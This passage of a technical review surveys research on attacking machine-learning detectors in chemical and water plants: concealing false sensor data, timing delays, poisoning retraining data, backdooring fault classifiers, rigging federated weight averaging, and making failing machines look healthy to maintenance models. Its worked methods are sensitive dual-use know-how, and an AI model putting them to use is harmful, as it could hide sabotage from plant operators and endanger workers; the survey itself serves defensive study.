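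When the detector uses a neural network, the conditions an attack must meet are nonlinear. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore replace the network with a linear approximation around the current readings, solve the linear problem for a small step, and check the result against the real network. If the step would raise an alarm, they halve its size and try again. Otherwise, they repeat the process from the new readings until they find no further improvement. This finds a good attack, but not necessarily the best one.

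They tested the method on the simulated Tennessee Eastman process, with detectors on five critical sensors: reactor pressure, reactor temperature, reactor level, separator level and stripper level. The training data came from 20 simulated runs of 72 hours. Neural networks predicted the sensor readings more accurately than linear regression did, but attackers could often shift the readings further, sometimes much further, when the detector used neural networks. Averaging the predictions of the two kinds of model did not remove this weakness. The stripper level was the easiest reading to falsify and the reactor temperature was the hardest. The paper shows these results in charts, without exact figures.

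The comparison probably understates the networks' weakness, because the method finds the best attack on a linear detector but may miss the best attack on a network. But the setup helps the attacker against both kinds of detector, because the 36 other measurements fed the predictions but had no detectors of their own. In the example with three thermometers, the detector on the thermometer that the attacker didn't alter limited the attack, so a plant that checked every sensor would restrict an attacker more.

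### Trading disruption against detection

A fixed threshold divides attacks into those that raise an alarm and those that don't, but in practice detection is a matter of probability. Ye and Tang (2025), in *Optimal Construction of Data Injection Attacks on Process Systems*, let the attacker trade damage against the risk of discovery. Their attack adds random noise to the measurements, and the attacker chooses the noise to minimise

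−D(process under attack ‖ normal process) + λ · D(readings under attack ‖ normal readings)

"Process" here covers both the true state of the plant and the controller's estimate of it. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when the two are identical. The first term rewards disruption and the second penalises readings that look unusual. A larger λ makes the attacker more cautious.

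For a single reading with a normal variance of 1, noise of variance v gives

D = ½[v − ln(1 + v)]

Noise with a variance of 0.5 gives a divergence of 0.047, and noise with a variance of 2 gives 0.45. Quadrupling the variance makes the readings almost ten times as distinguishable by this measure, so small amounts of noise are disproportionately hard to detect. Ye and Tang also show that, if λ is large enough, the best noise averages zero, so the readings keep their usual average and only scatter more widely. The controller reacts to the false scatter and disturbs the real process.

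The simulation used a linear approximation of two stirred reactors in series, each with one measurement of concentration and one of temperature. The detector was a likelihood-ratio test, which misses the fewest attacks for a given false-alarm rate. A higher λ meant a more cautious attacker. When λ rose from 6 to 7, both the disruption of the controller's estimates and the probability of detection fell sharply. Above 11, the probability of detection kept falling, but the disruption hardly changed.

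Altering either measurement in the first reactor gave the attacker a better trade-off between disruption and detection than altering those in the second, probably because the first reactor feeds the second and passes its disturbances on. Altering more measurements caused more disruption but also raised the probability of detection, roughly in proportion.

The attack may be easier to detect than this analysis suggests. The formula for the readings under attack adds the noise to normal process data but omits the extra fluctuations the attack causes in the process, which the sensors would also measure. The test also judges one set of readings at a time, whereas a detector that combined readings over several minutes would have more evidence. Ye and Tang also assume that the attacker fully knows the process model, an assumption they describe as conservative.

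### Tests on water-treatment data

Chemical plants rarely publish data from attacks, so researchers have used data from water systems instead. One widely used dataset comes from SWaT, a small working water-treatment plant in Singapore built for research. It covers seven days of normal operation and four days in which researchers carried out 36 attacks, such as making tanks overflow or run dry.

Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, asked how many sensors an intruder would have to falsify to hide an attack. Their detector used an LSTM network to forecast the next readings from the previous ones. It summed the residuals, the differences between forecast and reported readings, over ten time steps, but ignored the part of each residual within one standard deviation of its usual average. A false reading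 whose residual stayed within this margin would never add to the sum, however long it lasted.

Forecasting makes the attacker's calculation harder because each false reading changes the network's next forecast, which the next false reading has to match. As a result, following the calculated slope sometimes made the residuals larger. The researchers overcame this by searching for a suitable step size each time.

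They treated two pairs of consecutive attacks as single attacks, which left 34. The table shows the results for a detector that monitored only continuous readings, such as levels and flows, and for one that also monitored the states of pumps and valves.

| | Continuous readings only | Continuous readings, pumps and valves |
|---|---|---|
| Signals monitored | 12 | 26 |
| Attacks detected before concealment | 24 of 34 | 29 of 34 |
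| Detected attacks then hidden | 23 of 24 | 27 of 29 |
| Average number of signals falsified | 2.87 | 3.74 |

One falsified signal can hide anomalies in several others, because the detector uses it to forecast them. In an attack that drained a tank, four signals triggered the alarm, but falsifying a single level reading brought all four back under their thresholds. Attacks that triggered alarms on more signals required more falsified signals to hide. With continuous readings only, the average was 5.63 for attacks that had triggered alarms on six or more signals and 1.4 for the rest.

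The averages are for a well-placed attacker, because Zizzo and colleagues chose the signals separately for each attack. An intruder with access to three particular sensors would probably do worse than the average of 2.87 suggests. The attacker also knew the detector and how the process would develop, apart from random sensor noise. That noise was enough to expose the three attacks that the method failed to hide. When the researchers trained a second detector of the same design on the same data, 18 of the 23 hidden attacks on continuous readings also went undetected by it, but only 15 of the 27 in the mixed case did.

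The attacker could also send false data to the detector without affecting what the controllers received. This matters because earlier research cited by Zizzo and colleagues, in which both received the same false data, found no effective attack even with full knowledge of the detector and of future process states.

### Replayed data and attacks without knowledge of the detector

In a replay attack, the attacker sends recorded normal readings in place of live ones, which seems to need no calculation. This works well if the attacker can replace every signal, but if they can replace only some, the recorded values clash with the live ones. In tests by Zizzo and colleagues, replay needed an average of 10.26 signals in the mixed case, compared with 3.74 for the calculated attack. When the attacker controlled only the continuous readings, replay hid just two attacks, because the pumps and valves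 still reported their true states.

*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* compares replay with two other concealment methods on an autoencoder detector. The white-box method finds the reading with the largest residual, tries other values from that reading's normal range, and keeps the one that reduces the total error most. The black-box method needs only recordings of normal operation. The researchers used these recordings to train a second autoencoder, which turns abnormal readings into similar ones that look normal. They then corrected physically impossible combinations in its output, such as a pump that is off but has a speed above zero.

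The researchers tested the methods on data from a simulated water network with 43 signals and from WADI, a physical water-distribution testbed with 82. The table gives the detector's recall, the share of abnormal samples that it flags. For the 4-, 10- and 20-signal cases, they picked signals that favoured the attacker.

| Signals altered | Simulated network (replay / white-box / black-box) | Physical testbed (replay / white-box / black-box) |
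|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.68 / 0.35 / 0.49 | 0.44 / 0.12 / 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.78 / 0.22 / 0.35 | 0.65 / 0.08 / 0.32 |
| 20 | 0.93 / 0.22 / 0.38 | 0.87 / 0.07 / 0.41 |
| Those of one local controller | 0.36 / 0.34 / 0.34 | 0.64 / 0.12 / 0.36 |
| All | 0 / 0.14 / 0.14 | 0.07 / 0.07 / 0.31 |

Partial replay often made the attack easier to detect. In the simulated network, replaying 20 of the 43 signals raised recall from 0.60 to 0.93. The paper concludes that replay fails unless the attacker controls at least 95% of the signals, but its results support this better for the simulation than for the testbed, where replaying four well-chosen signals lowered recall from 0.68 to 0.44. Even in the simulation, replaying the signals of one local controller lowered recall to 0.36, perhaps because signals from the same part of the network stay consistent with each other.

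The black-box results are more worrying for a plant operator because the attacker never sees the detector or its output. The method needs only recordings of normal operation, which a plant makes continuously, whereas building a substitute for a fault classifier requires recorded faults. Using a quarter of the recordings, about three and a half days' worth on the testbed, the attack reduced recall to 0.16 in the simulation and 0.24 on the testbed. The same false data also worked against other detector designs. With all signals altered in the simulation, recall fell from 0.63 to 0.12 for an LSTM detector and from 0.67 to 0.18 for a convolutional one. Any accurate detector has to learn the plant's normal patterns, so data that follow those patterns can evade several detectors.

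The researchers also ran a live trial on the testbed, with five physical manipulations lasting 1 to 22 minutes. The detector detected four of them. When the researchers used either method to alter the readings sent to the detector, it detected none. The black-box method took about five milliseconds per sample, which was fast enough because new samples arrived only every ten seconds. However, the attacker in the trial controlled all 62 recorded signals, and the researchers simulated the interception of the data instead of breaking into the network.

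Concealed attacks can also be used to train a detector. Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, trained classifiers on normal SWaT data and 112,480 altered attack samples, and report 95% accuracy in detecting the original attacks. But they made the altered samples from the same attack recordings they used for the test. About 88% of the data in those recordings shows normal operation, so a classifier that never raised an alarm would be about 88% accurate.

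### Attacks on the timing of data

A reading can mislead even if nobody changes its value, because it may arrive late. The resulting error is roughly the rate at which the quantity is changing multiplied by the delay:

error ≈ (dx/dt) × Δt

If a tank fills at two litres per second and the command to close the valve arrives half a second late, the tank receives one litre too much, even though every instrument reading is correct. The same delay would have almost no effect on a steady temperature, which hardly changes in half a second. Timing attacks are therefore better suited to batch operations, which start and stop, than to a continuous process running at a constant rate.

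Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues tested this kind of attack in *Baiting AI* (2026), using a physical testbed that mixes liquids in a tank. Their attack software learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning), guided by a score that rewarded disturbing the process and penalised actions likely to be detected. It learned when to delay signals between the controller and the valves or level sensor. Small delays added up to inaccurate mixtures and extra valve movements, which wear the valves out sooner.

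The attack's effect on the five neural-network detectors depended strongly on how much the attacker knew about them. With no knowledge of the detector, the attack reduced recall by 17% to 28%, so the detector still caught most of what it had caught before. Partial knowledge increased the reduction to between 29% and 69%, and full knowledge increased it to as much as 99.95%.

Pasikhani and colleagues expect the attack to carry over most easily to blending, dosing and filtration, where ordinary variation can hide small delays. They consider fast motion control and safety loops harder targets because even delays of a few milliseconds may stand out. They did not test detectors based on physical rules, such as a check that the volume in a tank matches the flow into it. A learned attack also needs training, and training it on a working plant would cause disturbances that staff might notice.

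Delays can also affect how a detector groups its data, because many detectors calculate averages or counts over windows of time. A message that arrives slightly early or late can end up in a different window. In *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi (2026) studied this effect in detectors that monitor network traffic. They shifted the timing of malicious messages in two recorded datasets by up to one second, while the detectors used two-second windows. The attacker did not need to query the detector or know how it worked.

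For one type of slow traffic designed to exhaust a server's connections, a neural network missed 96% of the windows it had previously flagged. For several other types, including an attack of the same general category in the other dataset, the share was close to zero. Some of the missed windows were ones the attack had emptied completely, which left the detector with nothing to classify.

Ennaji and colleagues did not test models that monitor temperatures, pressures or flows. Such models often use windows too, but moving one reading of a slowly changing temperature into the next window would barely change either window's average. Counts of events, such as valve movements or pump starts, would probably change more.

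## What if the training data or the model itself is tampered with?

The attacks described so far falsify the model's inputs without changing the model. An attacker who can change the training data can instead make the model treat an abnormal reading as normal. Such an attacker gets another opportunity each time a plant retrains its model.

### Why retraining is an entry point

A chemical plant changes over time as catalysts lose activity, deposits build up in heat exchangers, new feedstock arrives, and crews replace pumps and instruments. The data drift as a result, and an anomaly detector trained on last year's data may raise alarms while the plant is running well. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, cite two examples. Drift between two recordings from the same testbed made a detector trained on the older one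 useless, and a model of an industrial boiler needed retraining because operators fed the boiler in varying ways.

The usual remedy is to retrain the model on recent data, which then help define what counts as normal. Suppose a detector's expected temperature is 100 °C and it raises an alarm if a reading differs from that by more than 1 °C. Each month, engineers discard any readings that raised an alarm and move the expected value halfway towards the average of the rest. A false reading of 105 °C would raise an alarm immediately. But if an attacker reports 100.9 °C for a month, the expected value moves to 100.45 °C. If the attacker stays 0.9 °C above the expected value every month, it reaches 104.05 °C after nine months, and a reading of 105 °C no longer raises an alarm.

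Discarding readings that raised an alarm slows this attack but doesn't stop it, because each month's false data only need to be close to what the detector already accepts. But a true reading of 100 °C would now raise an alarm, so the attacker can't stop sending false readings without exposing the attack. To avoid this, the attacker needs a model that accepts both the old and the new values. A neural network can accept both because it can represent several patterns of normal operation at once.

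### Poisoning a detector step by step

Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai tested this kind of attack on autoencoders. Their attacker controls one sensor, and its false readings reach both the controller and the detector. The attacker also knows the detector completely, including when it will next be retrained. The task is to choose poisoning data P that

minimise L(A, w*), where w* minimises L(D ∪ P, w)

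subject to r(P) ≤ τ and r(N) ≤ τ

Here L is the squared reconstruction error, A is the attack that the detector should later miss, D is the genuine training data, and w* is the set of weights learned from D and P together. The conditions keep the residual r below the threshold τ for both the poisoning data and normal data N. Without the condition on normal data, many false alarms could reveal the poisoning.

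Two methods can generate the poisoning data. One moves the false signal from normal towards the planned attack, retrains a copy of the detector, and takes a smaller step whenever an alarm sounds. The other works backwards through the training process to calculate how each change in the poisoning data would alter the detector's final weights.

They tested both methods on data from SWaT, the water-treatment testbed, using seven attacks that falsify a tank level. In most of these, the false level differed from the true one by the whole normal range of the signal. They tried each attack with four input window lengths, making 28 cases. The stepwise method succeeded in 25 and the gradient-based method in 20. The successful attacks needed between 1 and 39 poisoning sequences.

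Several features of the test favoured the attacker. The detector monitored only three or four of the dataset's 51 signals per attack, so few other readings could contradict the false one. The default threshold was also loose, at 0.2 on a scale where a signal's normal range is 1. Kravchik and colleagues found they could lower it to 0.05 without causing false alarms on this dataset. They tested three of the attacks at 0.1, where poisoning needed more data and often failed. Longer input windows also made poisoning harder but slightly worsened detection.

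Time also limits the attacker. On artificial wave signals, the attacker often needed several times as much poisoning data as original training data. The researchers found that an attacker with unlimited time could make the detector accept almost any false signal, but they note that the plant's own drift would undo the poisoning in the meantime and that operators might notice a long attack.

*Can't Boil This Frog*, an earlier preprint by Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), reached the opposite conclusion, reporting that their autoencoder resisted poisoning for all ten relevant SWaT attacks. The success rate therefore seems to depend heavily on details of the set-up, and 25 out of 28 is not a good estimate for other detectors.

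### Poisoning a simulated chemical plant

A working plant responds to a false sensor reading in ways that recorded data can't show. In *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) therefore repeated the experiment on the simulated Tennessee Eastman process with its controllers running. They designed four attacks, each falsifying one sensor for about two to three hours, to make the simulated plant pass a limit and shut down only after the false readings had stopped. The table shows how many alerts the detector raised.

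| Simulated attack | Alerts without poisoning | Alerts after poisoning | Poisoning sequences used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 276 | 0 | 11 |
| 2 | 349 | 71 | 5 |
| 3 | 73 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 133 | 0 | 4 |

The 71 remaining alerts came just before the shutdown, too late to be useful as a warning.

These attacks were much harder to prepare than those on recorded data. The controllers reacted to each false reading and changed many other signals, which could trigger the detector. Poisoning also disturbed the process, so it could shut the plant down before the attacker was ready. The same attack could cause a shutdown at one moment but not at another. The researchers therefore trained two extra models on many simulated runs, one to predict how the plant would respond and another to predict whether it would shut down. A real attacker would need an accurate simulation of the target plant, because experiments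 on the plant itself would cause the disturbances the attacker wants to avoid.

Knowledge of the detector mattered too. When Kravchik and colleagues used poisoning data prepared for an autoencoder against a different type of detector, a convolutional network, the attack failed in all 70 configurations they tested on artificial signals. The data reduced the convolutional network's residual about as much as the autoencoder's, but not enough to bring it below the threshold, so a looser threshold might have let some of the attacks through.

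### Contaminated historical records

Many plants train a detector offline on a file exported from the historian. Abnormal data can enter that file without anyone touching a sensor. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of this contamination eleven detectors could tolerate, again using SWaT data.

They contaminated the normal training data in three ways: by adding randomly chosen attack samples, by adding the attack samples closest to average normal operation, and by adding slight noise to normal samples. The number of added or altered samples was 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the original training set. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are correct:

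F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect detector scores 1. The table compares each detector's score after clean training with its lowest score under any of the twelve combinations.

| Detector | Basis of the anomaly score | F1, clean training | Lowest F1, contaminated training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Error in rebuilding a sequence | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor | Density compared with nearby samples | 0.88 | 0.22 |
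| Angle-based detector | Angles to nearby samples | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| Autoencoder | Error in rebuilding one sample | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-nearest sample | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| One-class support vector machine | Boundary around normal data | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| PCA | Error in rebuilding one sample | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Histogram-based detector | Rarity of each value | 0.77 | 0.76 |
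| Cluster-based detector | Distance to large clusters | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Isolation forest | Ease of separating a sample from the rest | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Minimum covariance determinant | Distance from a robust average | 0.73 | 0.60 |

About 12% of the samples in the main test were attacks, so a detector that raised an alarm on every sample would score 0.22. The three detectors that rely on nearby samples did no better than that in their worst cases. Adding random attack samples equal to just 1% of the training set lowered their scores to between 0.31 and 0.40. The LSTM autoencoder, which had the best score before any attack samples were added, fell to 0.44 with the same amount.

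The nearest-neighbour detector scores each sample by its distance to the fifth-nearest training sample, so five similar attack samples in the training data are enough to make a later sample like them look normal. A few abnormal samples usually have less influence on PCA, because it calculates its components from the variation in the whole dataset.

PCA's stability does not make it safe from a skilled attacker. Ozbek and colleagues chose samples by simple rules rather than optimising them against each detector. They note that earlier researchers had distorted PCA detectors with deliberately designed data. Some of the stable detectors also performed poorly even after clean training, with PCA missing 31% of attack samples and the isolation forest missing 42%.

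The noise had almost no effect, but it was very small (about 0.15 standard deviations) and was added to at most a tenth of the samples. A persistent error in one instrument could do more damage.

How the researchers split the data probably made contamination look more harmful than it would be for an unfamiliar attack. For most of the detectors, they divided the samples at random, so an attack sample in the training data could have been recorded seconds before or after one in the test data. The LSTM autoencoder may even have trained on some of the attack samples it was later tested on. The results are therefore most relevant to a fault that recurs after someone has recorded it as normal. However, the researchers also gave the detectors an advantage by setting the alarm thresholds on clean, correctly labelled data that included attacks. A plant with contaminated training records may not have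 such data.

### Backdoors

A poisoned detector misses an attack whenever it happens. A backdoored model works normally until a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears in its input. An attacker who controls training can plant a backdoor by minimising two errors together:

L(w) = L_clean(w) + λ · L_trigger(w)

L_clean is the model's error on ordinary data. L_trigger measures how far the model is from giving the attacker's chosen output when the trigger is present, and λ sets the weight of L_trigger.

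For example, suppose a fault classifier has a clean loss of 0.11 but gives the attacker's chosen label a probability of only 10% when the trigger is present, so its trigger loss is 2.30. With λ = 0.1, the total is 0.11 + 0.23 = 0.34. A backdoored version might have a clean loss of 0.12 and a trigger loss of 0.05, for a total of 0.125. Training on this objective therefore favours the backdoored version, even though it is slightly worse on ordinary data. An attacker who can only supply data gets a similar effect by adding mislabelled examples that contain the trigger, and their share of the training data plays the role of λ.

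Much of the early work on backdoors concerned images. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) gives the example of a face-recognition system that identifies people chosen by the attacker as a company's chief executive. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) lists later demonstrations on other kinds of models, including those that generate data or learn by trial and error.

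Research on industrial data is more recent. Ozbek and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Jiang and colleagues on backdoors in anomaly detectors for industrial control systems. *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jean and Kuniyilh, 2026) describes a backdoor planted in a model that detects faults in a simulated power grid. The backdoor lowered accuracy on clean data only from 0.87 to 0.84, but inputs containing the trigger made the model misclassify faults.

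Most of the evidence for taking backdoors seriously in fault diagnosis of chemical processes and machines still comes from other fields. Attackers also face problems in a plant that they don't face with a collection of images. They need access once to plant the backdoor and again to insert the trigger, unless the trigger is a combination of readings that occurs in normal operation. The trigger must also survive sensor noise, averaging and the compression that many data historians apply.

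A working backdoor is hard to find by ordinary testing, because clean data never activates it. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* that large neural networks can memorise poisoned samples without performing much worse on other data.

### Model files, suppliers and shared training

A trained model reaches the plant as a file, together with the software that runs it. Some common file formats can contain code that runs when the file is opened, so a tampered file can run an attacker's program with the same access rights as the monitoring software. Other formats store only numbers, which removes that risk, but the model can still contain a backdoor because a backdoor is stored in the model's weights, which are numbers.

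The settings around a model matter as much as its weights. If someone doubled every standard deviation that a PCA detector uses to scale its measurements, each standardised deviation would halve. T² and Q, which depend on the squares of these deviations, would fall to a quarter of their correct values, and many faults would no longer reach the alarm threshold. Making this change would take no knowledge of machine learning. A faulty or malicious update to a third-party library that prepares the data could have the same effect.

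Plants often buy models or have a vendor train them in the cloud, so their own staff may never see the training data. Zhao and colleagues list outside data suppliers as one route for poisoned data. *Security and Privacy of Digital Twins for Advanced Manufacturing* (Zemskov, Fu and colleagues, 2024) adds compromised hardware and software components, and employees with enough access to replace devices or alter programs. A vendor that supplies the same model to many plants could also pass a compromised version to all of them.

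Several sites can train a model jointly without sharing their raw data, an approach called federated learning. Each site trains a copy on its own records and sends the weights to a central server, which in the simplest version averages them:

w_new = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) / n

Federated learning protects commercially sensitive data, but the server can't inspect the records behind each site's contribution. Simple averaging also gives a dishonest site more than its share of influence. Suppose ten sites take part and nine return weights close to the current ones, w. If the tenth wants the shared model to have weights v, it can send w + 10(v − w), and the average will be close to v. The server can prevent this by limiting the size of each contribution, but small malicious changes spread over many rounds are harder to detect.

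### Telling an attack from an accident

Training on an unrecognised fault can damage a detector in the same way as deliberate poisoning, and it is probably much more common because it requires no attacker. A heat exchanger may have been fouling for months before anyone noticed, or an engineer may have marked the wrong hours as abnormal. Ozbek and colleagues list missing labels, misaligned event times and carelessly merged exports as ways abnormal data can enter a training set meant to contain only normal data.

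Engineers can check for tampering by comparing copies of the same data. If a past temperature differs between the controller's log, the historian and the training file, something changed the value after the sensor reported it. This could be a conversion error, but not a labelling mistake, which leaves the values intact. The next step is to check who or what changed the file, and when. Zemskov and colleagues recommend tamper-proof logs and a traceable history for shared data, which make these comparisons more reliable.

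If the false value came from the sensor, all the copies will agree, so engineers need independent physical evidence. A laboratory sample, a second instrument or an energy balance can show whether the process changed. If it did, the training data probably contain a genuine fault, which maintenance records may later confirm. If only the reading changed, the cause may be an attack or a badly calibrated instrument. Two of the attacks that Kravchik and colleagues describe, a constant error and a stuck reading, look just like common sensor faults.

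Timing can help distinguish tampering from natural drift. Fouling and instrument ageing do not follow a retraining schedule, so a reading that moves a little further after each retraining is suspicious. Engineers need the complete record to check this. If they have discarded all data that raised an alarm, even natural drift will appear to stay just below the alarm threshold.

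## How can predictive maintenance be made to miss a failing machine?

A model that predicts remaining useful life helps the maintenance team decide when to repair a machine. An attacker who makes a worn machine look healthier can postpone the repair without touching the machine's controls. If the delay is long enough, the machine fails before the team repairs it.

### How a false reading postpones a repair

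Suppose a pump has a health index, a single number calculated from its vibration and temperature. The index stands at 0.2, falls by 0.01 a day and means failure at zero, so 20 days remain. The team does the work when the predicted life reaches 15 days, which normally happens on day 5. If an attacker adds a constant b to the index, the model's prediction on day t becomes

RUL(t) = (0.2 + b − 0.01t) / 0.01 = 20 + 100b − t

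| False offset b | Predicted life on day 0 | Day of the repair | True remaining life on that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 days | 5 | 15 days |
| +0.1 | 30 days | 15 | 5 days |
| +0.2 | 40 days | 25 | None: the pump failed on day 20 |

The delay equals the offset divided by the rate of wear, so a given offset delays repair longest on machines that wear slowly. If the index fell by only 0.001 a day, the smaller offset would postpone the repair by 100 days.

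A sudden offset of 0.2 makes the predicted life jump from 20 days to 40 overnight, which should look odd for a worn pump. A gradual drift is less obvious. If the attacker raises the false offset by 0.005 every day, the index seems to fall by only 0.005 a day. A model that estimates the rate of wear from the recent trend will adopt this slower rate. It then predicts (0.2 − 0.005t)/0.005 = 40 − t days, and the repair is again scheduled for day 25. The predicted life still rises, but gradually, as it might after a reduction in load.

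*Multi-Agent System-driven Digital Twins for predictive maintenance* (2026) describes one way to obtain such an index, using an autoencoder whose squared residual grows fairly predictably as a bearing or gear wears. A second model extrapolates that growth to estimate when the part will fail. With this design, false readings that keep an anomaly detector's residual small would also lengthen the part's predicted life.

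### Attacks on jet-engine data

The first attacks on life-prediction networks used C-MAPSS, a NASA dataset of simulated turbofan jet engines that wear out. Each engine has 21 sensors, and its life is measured in cycles of about one flight hour. *False Data Injection Attacks in Internet of Things and Deep Learning* (Mode, Calyam and Hoque, 2019) trained three networks on this dataset and then falsified the readings from three sensors. The attack added either a constant 0.02% to each reading or random amounts between 0.01% and 0.05%. It began at cycle 130, by which time the average engine had started to deteriorate, and lasted either 20 cycles or until the end of the engine's life.

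They measured the damage with the root-mean-square error (RMSE):

RMSE = √[average of (predicted life − true life)²]

The table gives this error, in cycles, for the networks that the attacks affected most (the convolutional network) and least (the GRU).

| Attack on three sensors | Convolutional network | GRU network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.50 | 5.36 |
| 20 cycles, constant shift | 31.46 | 17.64 |
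| 20 cycles, random shifts | 46.91 | 19.30 |
| To the end, constant shift | 85.07 | 35.38 |
| To the end, random shifts | 139.15 | 43.80 |

The shifts look tiny because they are percentages of the raw readings. If a sensor reads about 640 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a shift of 0.05% is 0.32, or roughly 0.6 standard deviations. The random shifts did more damage than the constant one, but they were probably larger on average (0.03% if spread evenly over their range), so the randomness itself may not have helped the attack.

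A smaller prediction error can be more dangerous than a larger one if engineers are more likely to believe it. For one engine, the GRU and LSTM predictions jumped to around 200 cycles while the true remaining life was falling below 100, which could persuade an engineer that the engine was healthy. The convolutional network's prediction rose above its starting value, and Mode and colleagues expect that people would take such a jump for a fault in the engine or the model.

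The effect of the 20-cycle attack lasted for more than 45 cycles. The GRU and LSTM networks take the last 80 cycles as input, so false readings stay in that input long after the attack has stopped. A GRU that used 70 cycles was less accurate on clean data, with an error of 6.89, but withstood the attacks better than the 80-cycle version. Choosing a model only for its accuracy on clean data can therefore make the system more vulnerable to attack.

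*Crafting Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Based Prognostics (Extended Version)* (Mode and Hoque, 2020) replaced these simple shifts with the gradient-sign attacks used against fault classifiers. Every normalised reading could move by up to 0.3. The table converts the percentage increases reported in the paper into cycles of error. The last column shows the error when Mode and Hoque calculated the shifts on one of the other two networks.

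| Network attacked | No attack | One-step attack | Iterated attack | Iterated attack calculated on another network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 7.92 | 26.2 | 39.1 | 30.5–31.1 |
| LSTM | 5.83 | 19.5 | 32.1 | 19.5–28.5 |
| GRU | 5.77 | 17.0 | 31.5 | 18.7–24.1 |

Shifts calculated on one network kept much of their effect on another, so an attacker doesn't need the target's weights. But all three networks were trained on data from the same engines. To train a substitute for a plant's model, an outsider would need similar run-to-failure records, which are scarce.

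### Making a failing machine look healthy

An RMSE of 30 cycles could mean that the model predicts failure 30 cycles too early or too late. Only a late prediction hides a failing machine, since an early one leads to unneeded maintenance instead.

The usual gradient attack doesn't choose between them. If the loss is the squared error (f − y)², where f is the predicted life and y the true one, its slope is

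2(f − y) · ∇f

The sign of f − y determines which way the attack shifts the estimate of remaining life. The attack raises the estimate further if the model already overestimates and lowers it further if the model underestimates. An attacker who wants a late repair would drop the factor f − y and follow ∇f, the gradient of the prediction.

In *ConfGuard*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) measured how far an attack could lower or raise an LSTM network's predictions of remaining life for simulated jet engines. For the median window of data, an attack could lower the prediction by 67.0 cycles but raise it by only 8.8. This may be partly because they capped remaining life at 125 cycles in training, which leaves the prediction for a healthy engine little room to rise.

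However, the median doesn't reflect the most important cases, which are engines close to failure. When an engine had fewer than 25 cycles left, the attack could still make it appear to need no maintenance in 22% of windows. Under the study's decision rule, an engine needed a predicted life of about 88 cycles to appear that way.

The team also tested a universal attack, which they credit to Basak and colleagues. It adds the same precomputed pattern to every window, so it needs no calculation during the attack. It shifted predictions by 65.3 cycles on average, and 70% of windows from healthy engines were then flagged for immediate maintenance. An attack can therefore cause a large average error and still be poor at hiding failures.

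### From jet engines to pumps, compressors and valves

A turbofan resembles a plant's large rotating machines in some ways, since it has a compressor, a turbine and bearings that wear gradually. But the simulated engines are much more uniform. They are all of one type, carry the same 21 sensors and run until they fail. A plant's pumps differ in size, fluid and load, often have only a few sensors each, and usually get repaired before they fail. Valves are even less like the engines, because a valve that stays in the same position for months produces little evidence of its condition until it has to move. This matters especially for safety equipment that operators rarely test.

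Results can differ greatly even between two sets of simulated engines. The universal attack that disturbed 70% of healthy windows in the simplest C-MAPSS subset disturbed only 5% in a subset with six operating conditions and two kinds of fault. Arunkumar and colleagues also calculated how often an attacker with a set budget could make a machine close to failure appear to need no maintenance, if the only check was that its predicted life stayed within a fixed range. The attacker could do so in 15% of cases for the simpler engines, 81% for the more varied ones and 50% for a real compressed-air unit from the Porto metro. The metro figure is based on only two failures of one machine.

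*Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Condition-Based Maintenance Capabilities* (Habibollahi Najaf Abadi, 2021) used vibration data from motor bearings on a test bench, some with deliberately introduced faults. Classifiers used 12 features, such as average and peak vibration, to identify a bearing as normal or as having one of three faults. The attacker knew the features and had similar training data but did not have the classifier, so they calculated gradient-sign shifts on a substitute network.

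At the largest shift, 0.05, the F1 score of a random forest (which combines the votes of many decision trees) fell from 1 to 0.83, and that of the weakest classifier fell from 0.96 to 0.52. A nearest-neighbour classifier hardly changed, scoring 0.99. But the attack hid very few faults. At a shift of 0.03, the random forest labelled 498 of 658 normal samples as faulty, but only 3 of about 3,700 faulty samples as normal. Of the other two classifiers with detailed results, one labelled four faulty samples as normal and the other labelled one. The attack counted any wrong label as a success, so an attack aimed specifically at the label "normal" might have hidden more faults. The tested attack also altered the 12 features directly, and there may be no vibration signal that would produce the altered combination.

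More recent work has tried to keep false data physically plausible. *Hierarchical Testing with Rabbit Optimization for Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on a model that monitors a fuel cell's ageing, using about 1,000 hours of data from a real test bench. A search algorithm looked for small changes that caused large errors while keeping every variable within its operating range. In one demonstration, the share of the variation that the predictions account for (R²) fell from 0.995 to 0.484.

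That result is hard to convert into hours of remaining life. The range limits also treat each variable separately, so a pressure and a flow could each be possible alone but not together. Hu and colleagues call their method black-box, but it uses the model's gradients to choose promising starting points, and an outsider would not have those gradients.

### How much evidence a false reading leaves

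A plant can use an anomaly detector to check the readings that feed its maintenance models. How well this protects the models depends on whether the detector responds to the same changes they do. Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors*, using recordings from a laboratory hydraulic rig with 17 sensor channels. Models estimated the condition of the rig's cooler, valve, pump and accumulator (a vessel that stores fluid under pressure).

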